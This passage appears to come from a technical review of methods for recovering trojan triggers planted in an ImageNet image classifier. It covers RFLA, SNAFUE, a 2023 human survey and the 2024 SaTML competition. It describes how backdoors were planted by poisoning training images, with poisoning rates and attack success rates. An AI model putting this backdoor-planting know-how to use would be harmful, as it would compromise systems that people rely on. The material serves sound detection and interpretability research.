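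The evidence comes from four pairs of classes, and the researchers picked the objects by hand. For three of the pairs, they chose from up to ten photographs of candidate objects. They then showed the six source pictures, out of 50, in which the pasted object most increased the network's confidence in the target class. The examples show that a person can sometimes identify a real flaw from these patches, but we can't estimate how often from them.

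### RFLA-Gen: retraining the generator itself

RFLA-Perturb produces one patch per search. In 2023 Casper and colleagues introduced RFLA-Gen, which continues training the generator until its ordinary outputs are adversarial patches. They describe the change in words, and in the notation used above it amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,x,t,l}\big[-\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(G_\theta(z), x, l, t)) + R(G_\theta(z))\big].$$

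RFLA-Gen optimises the generator's weights $\theta$ instead of the change $\delta$, and its objective also averages over the random input $z$. This trains the generator to turn almost any random input into a working patch, so the result is a distribution of patches rather than the single patch that RFLA-Perturb optimises. After training, each new patch takes a single pass through the generator, so generating many and keeping the best takes little computation.

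Tuning the weights probably also weakens the prior, because RFLA-Gen changes $\theta$, which stores what BigGAN has learned about photographs. With enough training, the generator could lose the ability to draw coherent objects, and the first term would not prevent this as long as the outputs still fooled the classifier. Casper and colleagues report that RFLA-Gen's patches look different from those of RFLA-Perturb. A later version, RFLA-Gen2, was entered in a competition in 2024.

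### SNAFUE: searching for real photographs

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces SNAFUE, or "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", a method designed to find copy/paste attacks without a person having to guess which objects to try. An embedding represents a picture as a list of latents. The later layers of the network process two pictures with similar embeddings in similar ways, even if their pixels differ.

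The method begins by making synthetic patches much as RFLA-Perturb does, but it keeps only one of the disguise terms, the one that penalises resemblance to the target class. By default, the researchers made 30 patches and kept the ten that fooled the network best.

The next step requires candidate photographs, which can come from anywhere and need no labels. The reported total is 265,457. The listed sources are 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 100,000 from a small-format version of ImageNet, 57,500 from a catalogue of surfaces and materials, 37,953 from a collection called Broden, and four trojan triggers. These add up to 20,000 fewer than the reported total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

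SNAFUE runs every candidate photograph and synthetic patch through the network under inspection and records the latents of the penultimate layer. This gives a table $U$ with a row for each photograph and $V$ with a row for each of the ten patches. The researchers compute $U$ once and can reuse it for every attack on the same network. Testing all the photographs directly, by pasting each into 50 source pictures, would take about 13 million runs of the network for each attack.

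#### The two weightings

Some latents are active in all ten patches, and others only in one or two. The first weighting favours the consistent ones. If latent $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ across the patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right),$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A latent with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a ratio of 0.25 and gets the weight 0.75. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5 varies by more than its mean, so it gets the weight 0 and drops out.

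The second weighting is meant to favour the more successful patches. If patch $i$ raises the network's confidence in the target class by $c_i$ on average, its weight is

$$h_i = \frac{c_i - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}.$$

With three patches that raise the confidence by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 1.

SNAFUE then compares each photograph $n$ with each weighted patch by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers are in the same proportions:

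$$S_{ni} = \frac{\sum_j U_{nj}\, h_i w_j V_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j U_{nj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (h_i w_j V_{ij})^2}}.$$

Suppose a network had only the two latents from the first example, and one patch had activations of 2.2 and 3. After weighting, these become 1.65 and 0. A photograph with activations of 2 and 0 has a similarity of 1 with this patch, and one with activations of 2 and 2 has a similarity of about 0.71. The second photograph contains the right feature but scores lower because it also contains something else. The measure therefore gives higher scores to photographs with little besides the shared feature, which should help a viewer.

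In the published formula, the factor $h_i$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels whenever it is greater than zero. The second weighting therefore removes the least successful patch and otherwise has no effect on the similarities.

#### From 300 candidates to ten photographs

SNAFUE keeps the 300 photographs most similar to any of the patches. It leaves out those for which the network already ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels, because a photograph of a cicada, for example, would reveal nothing new if the target were "cicada". In a trojaned network, this filter could also discard photographs of the trigger. A network that has learned the fork trojan may well rank "cicada" among its top ten labels for a plain photograph of a fork, and the better it has learned the trojan, the more likely this becomes.

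The last step pastes each of the 300 photographs into 50 source pictures at random positions and keeps the ten photographs that most raise the network's confidence in the target class. This takes 15,000 runs of the network, which adds little to the computation needed to make the synthetic patches. The screening also means that the viewer sees only photographs the network has responded to. Nobody optimised the photographs' pixels, so they contain no hidden adversarial pattern of the kind that a synthetic patch may have.

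Casper and colleagues varied the number of photographs screened and the number of synthetic patches made, using 100 random pairs of classes. Screening more photographs made the chosen ones more effective. Increasing the number of synthetic patches from four to 64 made little difference, probably because the patches were so alike. Making only a few saves computing time, but their similarity also means that the search may keep finding the same weakness and miss others.

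### SNAFUE on flaws that nobody planted

The 2022 tests used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained normally on ImageNet, with no trojans. Casper and colleagues collected all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, which people had designed by hand in three earlier works. SNAFUE found photographs that worked as attacks for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases these showed features similar to the ones people had chosen, though SNAFUE also found some new features.

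For a broader test, the researchers took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and attacked towards the five classes with which the network most often confused it. This made 5,000 attacks with ten photographs each. A photograph's success rate is the share of source pictures that the network assigns to the target class with the photograph pasted in, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 photographs, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best photograph reached that rate in 963 of the 5,000 attacks. As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of real pictures of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these patches, 10.4% reached 50%. SNAFUE's photographs were therefore not much weaker than actual pieces of the target class, which would tell people nothing new about the network.

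Many of the sets were easy to describe. Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. They attribute others, such as red and orange cars producing the label "fiddler crab", to how the network represents pictures.

SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. With pedestrian detection by self-driving cars in mind, the researchers tried to make the network misclassify ten classes of clothing as ten classes of traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source pictures, but only one of the 1,000 photographs did. A little over half of the photographs (54%) worked on at least one source picture, which is an easy test to pass with 50 pictures to try.

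Casper and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with SNAFUE or with copy/paste attacks in general. Perhaps no ordinary object reliably makes the network label an apron as a fire engine, and the synthetic patches work because they contain patterns that photographs don't. In that case a better search would not help. The result is less discouraging for finding trojans. "Fork" and "cicada" are unrelated too, but the attacker has made sure that an ordinary object produces the wrong label, so the search has something to find.

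Some sets of photographs were effective but hard to interpret. In an attack that made the network classify redbones as vizslas, both brown dog breeds, several of the ten photographs shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and nothing in them indicated which of these mattered. Other sets had no visible theme. In another attack, the network classified hippopotamuses as Indian elephants because the photographs showed African elephants, which the filter against the target class had failed to remove. SNAFUE can also miss a relevant photograph in the collection.

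### Clearer pictures from a narrower search

SNAFUE searches only a fixed collection of photographs, an extreme choice that favours recognisable pictures over a wide search. Stephen Casper told Filan that features made with a pretrained generator are usually much easier to interpret than features made from scratch. He added that a generator trained on a dataset might not be much better at recovering a trojan than the dataset itself. If so, using a generator loses part of the advantage that feature synthesis was supposed to have over a test set, because generators and test sets are both weakest on inputs unlike the photographs people already have.

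Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow raise a different objection in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Their own method optimises pixels directly under very light restrictions. They worry that a stronger prior can add artefacts that look sensible but do not reflect what the network has learned. This seems more serious for someone searching for an unknown trigger, because a viewer who gets noise from TABOR at least knows the method has failed. SNAFUE returns ten real photographs whether or not the trigger is among them, and a generator that cannot draw the trigger will still draw something else.

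Better generators can ease the trade-off because they draw more kinds of things well, which restricts the search less. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the quality of the generator ultimately limits their method. In 2023, Casper described diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, as the best tool for making adversarial features.

When the trojan's trigger was a fork, 98% of the participants who saw RFLA-Perturb's patches chose the fork, according to Casper and colleagues, compared with 71% of those who saw SNAFUE's photographs and only 1% of those who saw RFLA-Gen's pictures. Casper told Filan that RFLA-Gen's pictures had something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle and a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Participants had to choose from eight options, and they chose "bowl". Casper thought he would probably have answered "fork", because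 he knows from experience how strongly stripes can excite a network's feature detectors, though he admitted that he might be speculating.

RFLA-Gen's pictures contained a trace of the trigger, but it was behind a more conspicuous object. Looking at more pictures may not have helped, because they all come from one tuned generator. If its weights tend to produce spaghetti in the foreground, most of the ten pictures will probably have it. RFLA-Perturb starts a new search for each patch, so a misleading result in one need not recur in the next.

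## The 2023 survey of a thousand people

The scores for the fork come from a survey in which Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on twelve trojans. They asked 1,000 people what the resulting images reminded them of. Casper said on AXRP that he knew of no other paper that had compared feature synthesis methods this way.

### The twelve trojans

The network had four trojans of each type. The researchers picked triggers that look very different from one another. They drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000, so knowing that the wrong output is "albatross" doesn't help someone guess that the trigger is a clownfish. They also drew the source classes of the four class-universal trojans at random.

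| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
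| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

For each patch or style trojan, the researchers poisoned one training picture in 3,000, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million. For each natural-feature trojan, they relabelled about one in 1,500. The network learned the natural-feature trojans much less well, even though it had about twice as many false examples of each. Their success rates on validation photographs ranged from 31% to 43%, compared with 82% to 100% for the patch and style trojans.

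Casper gave Filan two reasons for this. Forks and apples come in many shapes, positions and orientations, and the object detector that found them made mistakes. If the researchers used the same detector to pick the validation photographs, its mistakes would also lower the measured success rate, because some of those photographs would contain no fork. Style transfer was uneven too, wiping out most of the content of some photographs and hardly changing others, but the network still learned the style trojans well.

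*Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li et al., 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported stronger trojans than the final version. All the patches and styles worked on at least 85% of source pictures, and all but one of the natural features worked on at least 50%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, compared with 2.9 in the final version. It is unclear whether the researchers retrained the network between the two versions or only measured it differently.

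The researchers had also secretly planted four more natural-feature trojans than the survey covered, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a page for the competition that followed. The 2.9-point drop was therefore presumably caused by sixteen trojans.

### What the participants saw

In a survey question, participants saw the ten images with the best loss for one trojan. They read that algorithms had synthesised the images and then answered the question "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" For the natural-feature trojans, the eight options were words instead of images.

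Participants had to judge resemblance. They weren't asked what the network would do or which pictures the trojan works on, so someone who chose the green star counted as having identified the trigger, even though the star works only on pictures of wallets.

The researchers wanted the wrong options to be moderately difficult, so they chose things that resemble the trigger in colour or meaning, but some questions were still harder than others. The alternatives to "doughnut" were all baked goods: muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie and croissant. The eight options for "sandwich" were all foods, including pizza, omelette and waffle. The alternatives to "apple" were bush, bottle, lettuce, goat, berries, clouds and shoes, so the choice was easy for anyone who saw a single round fruit. "Fork" appeared with a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet and a stapler, of which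 only the bowl is tableware.

Scores may also depend on whether the options were words or images. The word "apple" fits a picture of any apple, but a participant choosing among images of patches had to match the synthesised pictures to one particular smiley face or star. Directly comparing scores for natural features with scores for patches is therefore risky, and it is safer to compare methods on the same trojan, because the options stayed the same.

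Ten groups of 100 people took the surveys. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. The researchers let each person take only one survey, because someone who had seen a clear fork in one survey could have recognised a vague fork in the next.

Each survey had 13 questions: one for each trojan, plus an attention check with an unambiguous image. An appendix to the paper gives the total as 12, probably by mistake. Casper and colleagues report every score as a share of 100. They write that they surveyed 1,000 people and excluded the answers of those who failed the attention check, so either they recruited replacements or some groups had fewer than 100 valid answers.

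The uncertainty this adds is small. If $n$ people answer and a share $p$ of them choose the trigger, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$. With 100 people it is at most 0.05, as the researchers note, and with 90 it would be at most 0.053. A score of 50% for one trojan is thus accurate to within about ten percentage points in either direction.

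The formula accounts only for chance differences in who answered. Everyone in a group saw the same ten images for a given trojan, so the survey doesn't measure how much a score would change if the researchers ran the method again. This limitation matters most for RFLA-Gen, whose images all come from one tuned generator.

The participants were English-speaking adults who do paid tasks online. Casper compared them to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks. He could imagine cultural differences in how readily people see a fork in a vague picture, but he wasn't very worried because the triggers were ordinary things.

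Casper was more concerned that the survey did not explain how the methods work. He expected people who knew the methods to do better, so he called the results a probable lower bound. He had informally shown a few of the patch examples to people he knew, including Filan, and they usually got about two out of four right. That test is too small to show that they had an advantage over the survey participants, particularly as some methods scored well above 50% on patches in the survey.

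### Which methods worked on which triggers

Random guessing among eight options gives a score of 12.5%. The last column below shows each method's published average over all twelve trojans. The other columns show averages over the four trojans of each type, calculated from the scores for individual trojans.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
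| Inner Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

RFLA-Perturb did best of the single methods, averaging 47%. Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that TABOR or either Fourier version of feature visualisation worked.

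The ranking changes with the type of trigger. Target CPPN came fourth overall among the single methods but first on patches, 11 points ahead of RFLA-Perturb. RFLA-Perturb, SNAFUE and RFLA-Gen, the three methods that rely on photographs or on a generator trained on them, did best on natural features. They averaged between 71% and 80%, and no other single method exceeded 45%.

The paper includes target CPPN among the best methods, but the post *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited researchers to improve on these scores, leaves it out. The post lists adversarial patches, the two RFLA methods and SNAFUE as relatively successful, although target CPPN beat adversarial patches by seven points overall and by 14 on patch triggers.

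#### Changing only the prior

The clearest evidence that priors matter comes from the two versions of feature visualisation that target the output neuron, which differ only in how they represent the picture. The Fourier version averaged 12% and the CPPN version 37%. On the smiley face alone, they scored 12% and 97%.

The CPPN prior favours smooth areas of colour, and target CPPN scored 0% on wood grain. 83% of participants identified the fork despite its thin tines.

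Adversarial patches and RFLA-Perturb both optimise a patch, but only RFLA-Perturb uses an image generator. The generator made little difference on patch triggers, where adversarial patches averaged 48% and RFLA-Perturb 51%. On natural features, the averages were 25% and 80%. The gap was wider still without the fork, on which adversarial patches scored 90%. They scored 1% on the apple, 3% on the sandwich and 6% on the doughnut, compared with 61%, 99% and 61% for RFLA-Perturb. The two methods are less closely matched than the two versions of feature visualisation, because RFLA-Perturb can also include penalties that disguise the patch. Still, a generator trained on photographs seems to help most when the trigger is something that appears in photographs.

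None of the four natural features is an ImageNet class, but ImageNet has classes close to two of them, Granny Smith apples and bagels. BigGAN's training data therefore included similar images for those two. For sandwiches, the data had only related classes such as cheeseburgers, but the two RFLA methods still scored 99% and 100%.

SNAFUE, which searches a collection of photographs, averaged 77% on natural features and 29% on patches. To test whether the low patch score was due to images missing from the collection, such as cartoon smiley faces, Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers and ran SNAFUE again. It returned the true trigger among its ten photographs for only two of the four trojans, so missing images don't fully explain the low score.

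#### Inner neurons

Casper and colleagues conclude that visualising ten inner neurons was less effective than visualising the target neuron. This conclusion rests on the CPPN versions, which averaged 24% for the inner neurons and 37% for the target neuron. The Fourier versions both averaged 12%. Neither set of Fourier pictures helped people identify the trojans, so the choice of neuron could not make a difference there.

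With CPPN pictures of the inner neurons, 64% of participants identified the clownfish, 47% the apple and 39% the fork. The rule for choosing inner neurons tends to exclude any that respond only to a trigger. It may not have excluded neurons that respond to clownfish, because ImageNet has a class for anemone fish, the group that includes clownfish, and these neurons would already have been active on some validation photographs. But the target neuron gave higher scores on all three triggers, and the inner neurons did not make any other trigger visible to most people.

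### Scores for single trojans

On AXRP, Casper said that the synthesis methods ranged from very unhelpful to useful almost half the time. RFLA-Perturb scored 47% overall, but its scores varied widely between trojans.

| Trigger | TABOR | Inner Fourier | Target Fourier | Inner CPPN | Target CPPN | Adv. patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
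| Smiley face | 12% | 3% | 12% | 31% | 97% | 26% | 62% | 71% | 34% | 70% |
| Clownfish | 15% | 24% | 19% | 64% | 75% | 54% | 93% | 10% | 67% | 73% |
| Green star | 4% | 6% | 11% | 19% | 73% | 63% | 37% | 16% | 4% | 55% |
| Strawberry | 47% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 49% | 10% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Jaguar | 28% | 30% | 35% | 14% | 21% | 22% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | 32% | 14% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 3% | 16% | 43% | 8% | 4% |
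| Jellybeans | 45% | 26% | 14% | 18% | 1% | 33% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Wood grain | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 26% | 3% | 21% | 7% |
| Fork | 1% | 6% | 10% | 39% | 83% | 90% | 98% | 1% | 71% | 88% |
| Apple | 8% | 6% | 4% | 47% | 69% | 1% | 61% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Sandwich | 12% | 10% | 11% | 29% | 25% | 3% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Doughnut | 13% | 7% | 17% | 17% | 4% | 6% | 61% | 86% | 45% | 45% |

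In most cases, the ten images either revealed the trigger to a clear majority of participants or failed to reveal it to most of them. Only seven of the 108 scores for single methods fall between 40% and 60%. None of RFLA-Perturb's twelve scores lies between 38% and 60%. Nearly everyone identified the sandwich, the fork and the clownfish from its images, and almost nobody identified the jaguar or the jellybeans. RFLA-Gen's results are more extreme. All the participants who saw its images recognised the sandwich, but only 1% recognised the fork and none recognised the jellybeans.

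Because the results vary so much between trojans, the averages depend heavily on which twelve the researchers planted. RFLA-Perturb leads RFLA-Gen by six points overall. That is about four standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from sampling participants, so another thousand people looking at the same images would very probably produce the same order. But the lead comes entirely from the fork trojan. Without it, RFLA-Gen averages 45% over the remaining eleven and RFLA-Perturb averages 43%.

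The results also depend on the mix of trigger types. A third of the questions were about style triggers, which hardly anyone could identify with any method. Participants identified the other eight trojans 65% of the time on average with RFLA-Perturb, 56% with RFLA-Gen, and 53% with both target CPPN and SNAFUE. "Less than half" is an accurate summary of the survey, but without the style triggers, the same images would have led to a much more encouraging one.

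#### The strawberry and the green star

The strawberry trigger reversed the usual order of the methods. Only 1% of participants identified it with target CPPN, 9% with SNAFUE and 10% with RFLA-Perturb, compared with 47% with TABOR, which did poorly on most other triggers, and 69% with RFLA-Gen. RFLA-Perturb's low score can't be due to an inability to generate strawberries, since they are an ImageNet class and RFLA-Gen starts from the same generator.

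The strawberry patch works only on red wolves, and such class-universal triggers were generally harder to identify. Averaged over the nine methods, scores were 43% for the smiley face and clownfish, which work on any picture, and 24% for the green star and strawberry. Adversarial patches were an exception, scoring 40% on the first pair and 56% on the second. Because each group had only two triggers, the difference may come from the objects or from the wrong answers offered alongside them.

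Of the people who saw target CPPN's images, 73% chose the green star, more than with any other method. This is also surprising because the star should work only on wallets, and feature visualisation does not start from a photograph of one. Perhaps the star raises the orangutan logit even when no wallet is present, by too little to change the label but by enough to guide gradient ascent.

#### Strong trojans that nobody could see

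A trojan's success rate is a poor predictor of how easily people can identify its trigger. The elephant skin trigger made the network output "ice cream" every time, but participants identified it only 14% of the time on average across the nine methods. The sandwich trojan worked on 37% of photographs, yet at least 96% of participants identified it with each of three methods. Trojans triggered by natural features had the lowest success rates but were identified most often.

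This is encouraging for people looking for accidental faults, which tend to resemble the natural-feature trojans. Casper told Filan that he considered the natural-feature results the most relevant to practical debugging, at least for faults caused by dataset biases.

No method succeeded on style triggers by Casper and colleagues' standard. TABOR had the highest single score, 45% on jellybeans, and the highest average, 27%. The researchers don't credit it with recovering any styles, and suspect that its noisy images happened to look more like the correct option than like the others. The methods that did best on other triggers did no better than TABOR on styles. Target CPPN averaged 6% and scored zero on both elephant skin and wood grain.

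### All nine methods at once

The tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. According to the earlier version of the paper, this meant 90 images for each trojan, ten from each method. The group averaged 49%, the highest figure in the survey. Casper and colleagues take this result as support for using a toolbox of methods instead of looking for a single best one, though they acknowledge that the lead is not statistically significant.

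Before rounding, the combined set averaged 48.8% and RFLA-Perturb 47.5%. If each person's answers to different questions are independent, the standard error of an average over twelve trojans is

$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{12} \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{100}},$$

where $p_k$ is the score for trojan $k$. This gives about one percentage point for each average and 1.5 points for the difference between them. The observed difference of 1.3 points is smaller than its own standard error. The trojans themselves are evenly divided: the combined set did better on six of them and RFLA-Perturb on the other six.

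The combined set did not beat the best single method on any trojan. With RFLA-Gen's images alone, 86% of participants identified the doughnut, but only 45% did with all 90 images. For the strawberry, the score fell from 69% to 35%. Clear images from one method can evidently get lost among eight other sets that suggest something else.

Someone who knew in advance which method suited each trojan would do much better, averaging 72% if we take the best score in each row of the table. But nobody inspecting an unfamiliar network could make that choice, because the best method varies even among trojans of the same type. For the four patch trojans, target CPPN was best twice, and RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen were best once each.

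The combined set protects against choosing the wrong method. On each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, it scored above the average of the nine methods. Its lowest score among those eight was 35%, for the strawberry, whereas each individual method scored 10% or less on at least one of them. Despite RFLA-Gen's misleading picture of spaghetti, 88% of participants who saw the combined set still chose the fork. No method produced a good set of images for the four style trojans, and the combined set scored below the nine-method average on all of them.

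The comparison does not show why the combination helps. Participants in the tenth group saw nine times as many images as the others, and no group saw 90 images from RFLA-Perturb alone, so some of the benefit may come from the number of images rather than the variety of methods. A smaller set might also have worked better, because a third of the 90 images came from TABOR and the two Fourier versions, which had barely helped participants on their own. The survey did not test a combination without them.

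## The 2024 competition to beat the survey's best score

The survey's best score was 49%, from the combined images of all nine methods. From September 2023 to March 2024, Casper and his colleagues at MIT ran a public competition to beat it, as part of the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Entrants worked on the same trojaned ResNet-50 and could attempt two challenges.

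The first challenge repeated the survey with new methods. Each team submitted its code and ten machine-generated images for each of the twelve trojans, or other material such as text. The organisers then asked 100 contractors the same kind of multiple-choice questions as before. The prize for beating the survey's best score of 49% was $4,000. The rules published by MIT CSAIL excluded entries made entirely with other people's code, so nobody could win by running SNAFUE again.

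Entrants knew the twelve triggers because Casper and colleagues had already published them. A team could adjust its method until a known trigger, such as the fork, became visible, which is impossible when the trigger is unknown. The second challenge removed this advantage by using the four extra natural-feature trojans, which the researchers had planted secretly. Entrants knew the target classes but not the triggers. They could use any method to find the triggers but had one guess for each, and those who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000.

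### Prototype Generation: few restrictions and varied pictures

Tagade and Rumbelow's entry, Prototype Generation, is a form of feature visualisation that targets the output neuron and adjusts the pixels directly, without waves or a CPPN. The only restrictions are a light penalty on fine detail and random shifts, rotations and rescalings of the picture during the search. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) had measured how closely the pictures' activations inside a network matched those of natural images. This was a response to critics who considered feature visualisation untrustworthy because its pictures activate the inner layers in unnatural ways.

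The original method maximised the target logit. Tagade and Rumbelow dropped this objective for the competition because it tended to hide trojans behind the stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary training photographs. Filan had described much the same problem to Casper. Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the logit with a cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the numbers it compares, so a picture presumably gains less by activating the strongest features even more.

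They also added a diversity term, which rewards the pictures for a class for showing different features. If some of the cicada pictures already show wings, the others score higher by showing something else that the network associates with cicadas, which might be a fork. This works only if there are enough pictures, because a class with many natural features can fill the whole set without any picture showing the trojan.

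Tagade and Rumbelow report that the strong natural features still tended to crowd out the trojans. They think that capturing trojans reliably would require larger sets of pictures and careful tuning of the diversity term's weight, which may make the method hard to use for trojan detection at scale. Tuning is also easier when the trigger is known, because someone who doesn't know what to look for can't tell whether the weight is right.

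### TextCAVs: a ranked list of words

Angus Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, produced words rather than images. It scores each word by how strongly the network associates it with the target class, and the user reads the highest-scoring words. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a list of numbers that represents a concept in the network's latents. Earlier methods computed CAVs from example photographs of the concept, but TextCAVs needs only the concept's name.

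The method borrows its knowledge of words from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text together, which gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. Let $u(x)$ be CLIP's embedding of a photograph $x$ and $a(x)$ the classifier's penultimate latents for the same photograph. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train two linear maps, $h$ from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's latents and $g$ in the other direction, to minimise

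$$\|h(u(x)) - a(x)\|^2 + \|g(a(x)) - u(x)\|^2,$$

along with further terms that penalise any change when an embedding goes through one map and back through the other. One of these terms is $\|g(h(u(c))) - u(c)\|$ for a piece of text $c$. Text can enter the training only in this way, because an image classifier has no latents for a word.

After training, $v_c = h(u(c))$ is the concept vector for the word $c$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to that word is the rate at which the logit rises as the latents move in the direction $v_c$. In a ResNet-50 the logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate latents, so this is simply

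$$S_{c,k} = \sum_j w_{kj}\, v_{c,j}.$$

The formula contains no photograph. Once the maps exist, a user can type in a new word and get its score almost at once.

Ranking words by $S_{c,k}$ mostly returns the class itself. When Nicolson and colleagues did this with an ordinary ResNet-50, the top words for "bucket" included "crab buckets", "diaper pail" and "watering can". In the competition network, the trigger for "bucket" is an apple, which would have to compete with all of these. A person can strike out the expected words by hand. To automate this step, Nicolson ranked the words by the difference between the trojaned network and a clean one,

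$$S^{\text{trojaned}}_{c,k} - S^{\text{clean}}_{c,k}.$$

Suppose "pail" scores 9 in both networks, while "apple" scores 2 in the trojaned network and 0 in the clean one. "Pail" ranks far above "apple" in the trojaned network, but the difference between the two networks' scores is 0 for "pail" and 2 for "apple".

The subtraction needs a suitable clean network. The competition offered almost ideal conditions, because Casper and colleagues had made the trojaned network by training an existing one for two more passes. A customer who receives a network from a stranger has no such clean version to compare it with. The method also can only return words from a list, which Nicolson got by asking a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class.

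Nicolson and colleagues later tested the method on a fault more like one that could arise by accident. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no tube, pacemaker or other support device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports. Of the top 50 for atelectasis, 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The ranking used no subtraction, so the biased classifier's list was enough to reveal the fault. That classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for atelectasis on a test set with the same bias, compared with 0.68 on the ordinary test set, so a customer who tested it on similarly biased data would have seen nothing wrong.

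### FEUD: redrawing a rough patch

Hayden Moore, David Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute entered FEUD, short for "feature embeddings using diffusion". A reconstructed trigger may contain the right features in a form that nobody can recognise, so FEUD tries to turn it into a clear picture.

In the first stage, FEUD optimises a patch much as Brown and colleagues did, with penalties on roughness, low contrast and resemblance to the target class. Moore and Shriver's published code uses five pictures of the target class for the resemblance penalty. Its default patch is 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the planted patches. In the second stage, a captioning tool based on CLIP describes the patch in words. A diffusion model then takes the patch and caption and redraws the patch more realistically.

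The trojaned network is used only in the first stage. The later two stages include no test of whether the redrawn picture still produces the wrong output, so a mistaken caption can lead to a convincing picture of the wrong thing. For example, the caption for the wood grain trigger describes birds sitting on a tree branch.

### RFLA-Gen2: a retrained generator and a clean network

Jieun Yun and colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, modified RFLA-Gen to create RFLA-Gen2, which retrains BigGAN in the same way and also penalises patches that resemble the target class. The team mainly changed how it chose which patches to keep.

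Yun and colleagues reasoned that a trojan has side effects on similar classes. For example, a network that has learned to classify forks as cicadas might also confuse spatulas with cicadas, because spatulas share features with forks. Comparing the predictions of the trojaned network with those of a clean one shows which classes have become confused with the target. For natural-feature triggers, the team checked whether the network's label for a generated patch was among these classes. If so, the patch probably shows something related to the trigger; otherwise, it may be exploiting a weakness unrelated to the trojan.

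They also chose the most effective patches from several training runs. This addresses a weakness of RFLA-Gen in the 2023 survey, where a single tuned generator produced all ten images. For the fork trigger, a second run might have produced images of something other than spaghetti.

### The survey scores

RFLA-Gen2 won the first challenge and set a new record, so it scored above 49%, at least seven points more than the original RFLA-Gen. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

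UNIST (2024) credited the team's success to its careful tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before a run. Because the team knew the triggers, it could judge by eye whether a new setting made them clearer. The record therefore shows how well the method can display a trigger when its developers already know it. Someone with an unfamiliar network might choose worse settings.

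No other entry can have beaten 49%. FEUD came second, and its scores for each trojan, which Reese and colleagues published in 2026, average 45%. TextCAVs and Prototype Generation therefore scored no higher than 45%. All three fell short of the 47% that RFLA-Perturb reached on its own in 2023.

FEUD's scores can also be compared with those of ordinary adversarial patches, which resemble the output of its first stage.

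| Trigger | Adversarial patch, 2023 | FEUD, 2024 | What FEUD's caption describes |
|---|---|---|---|
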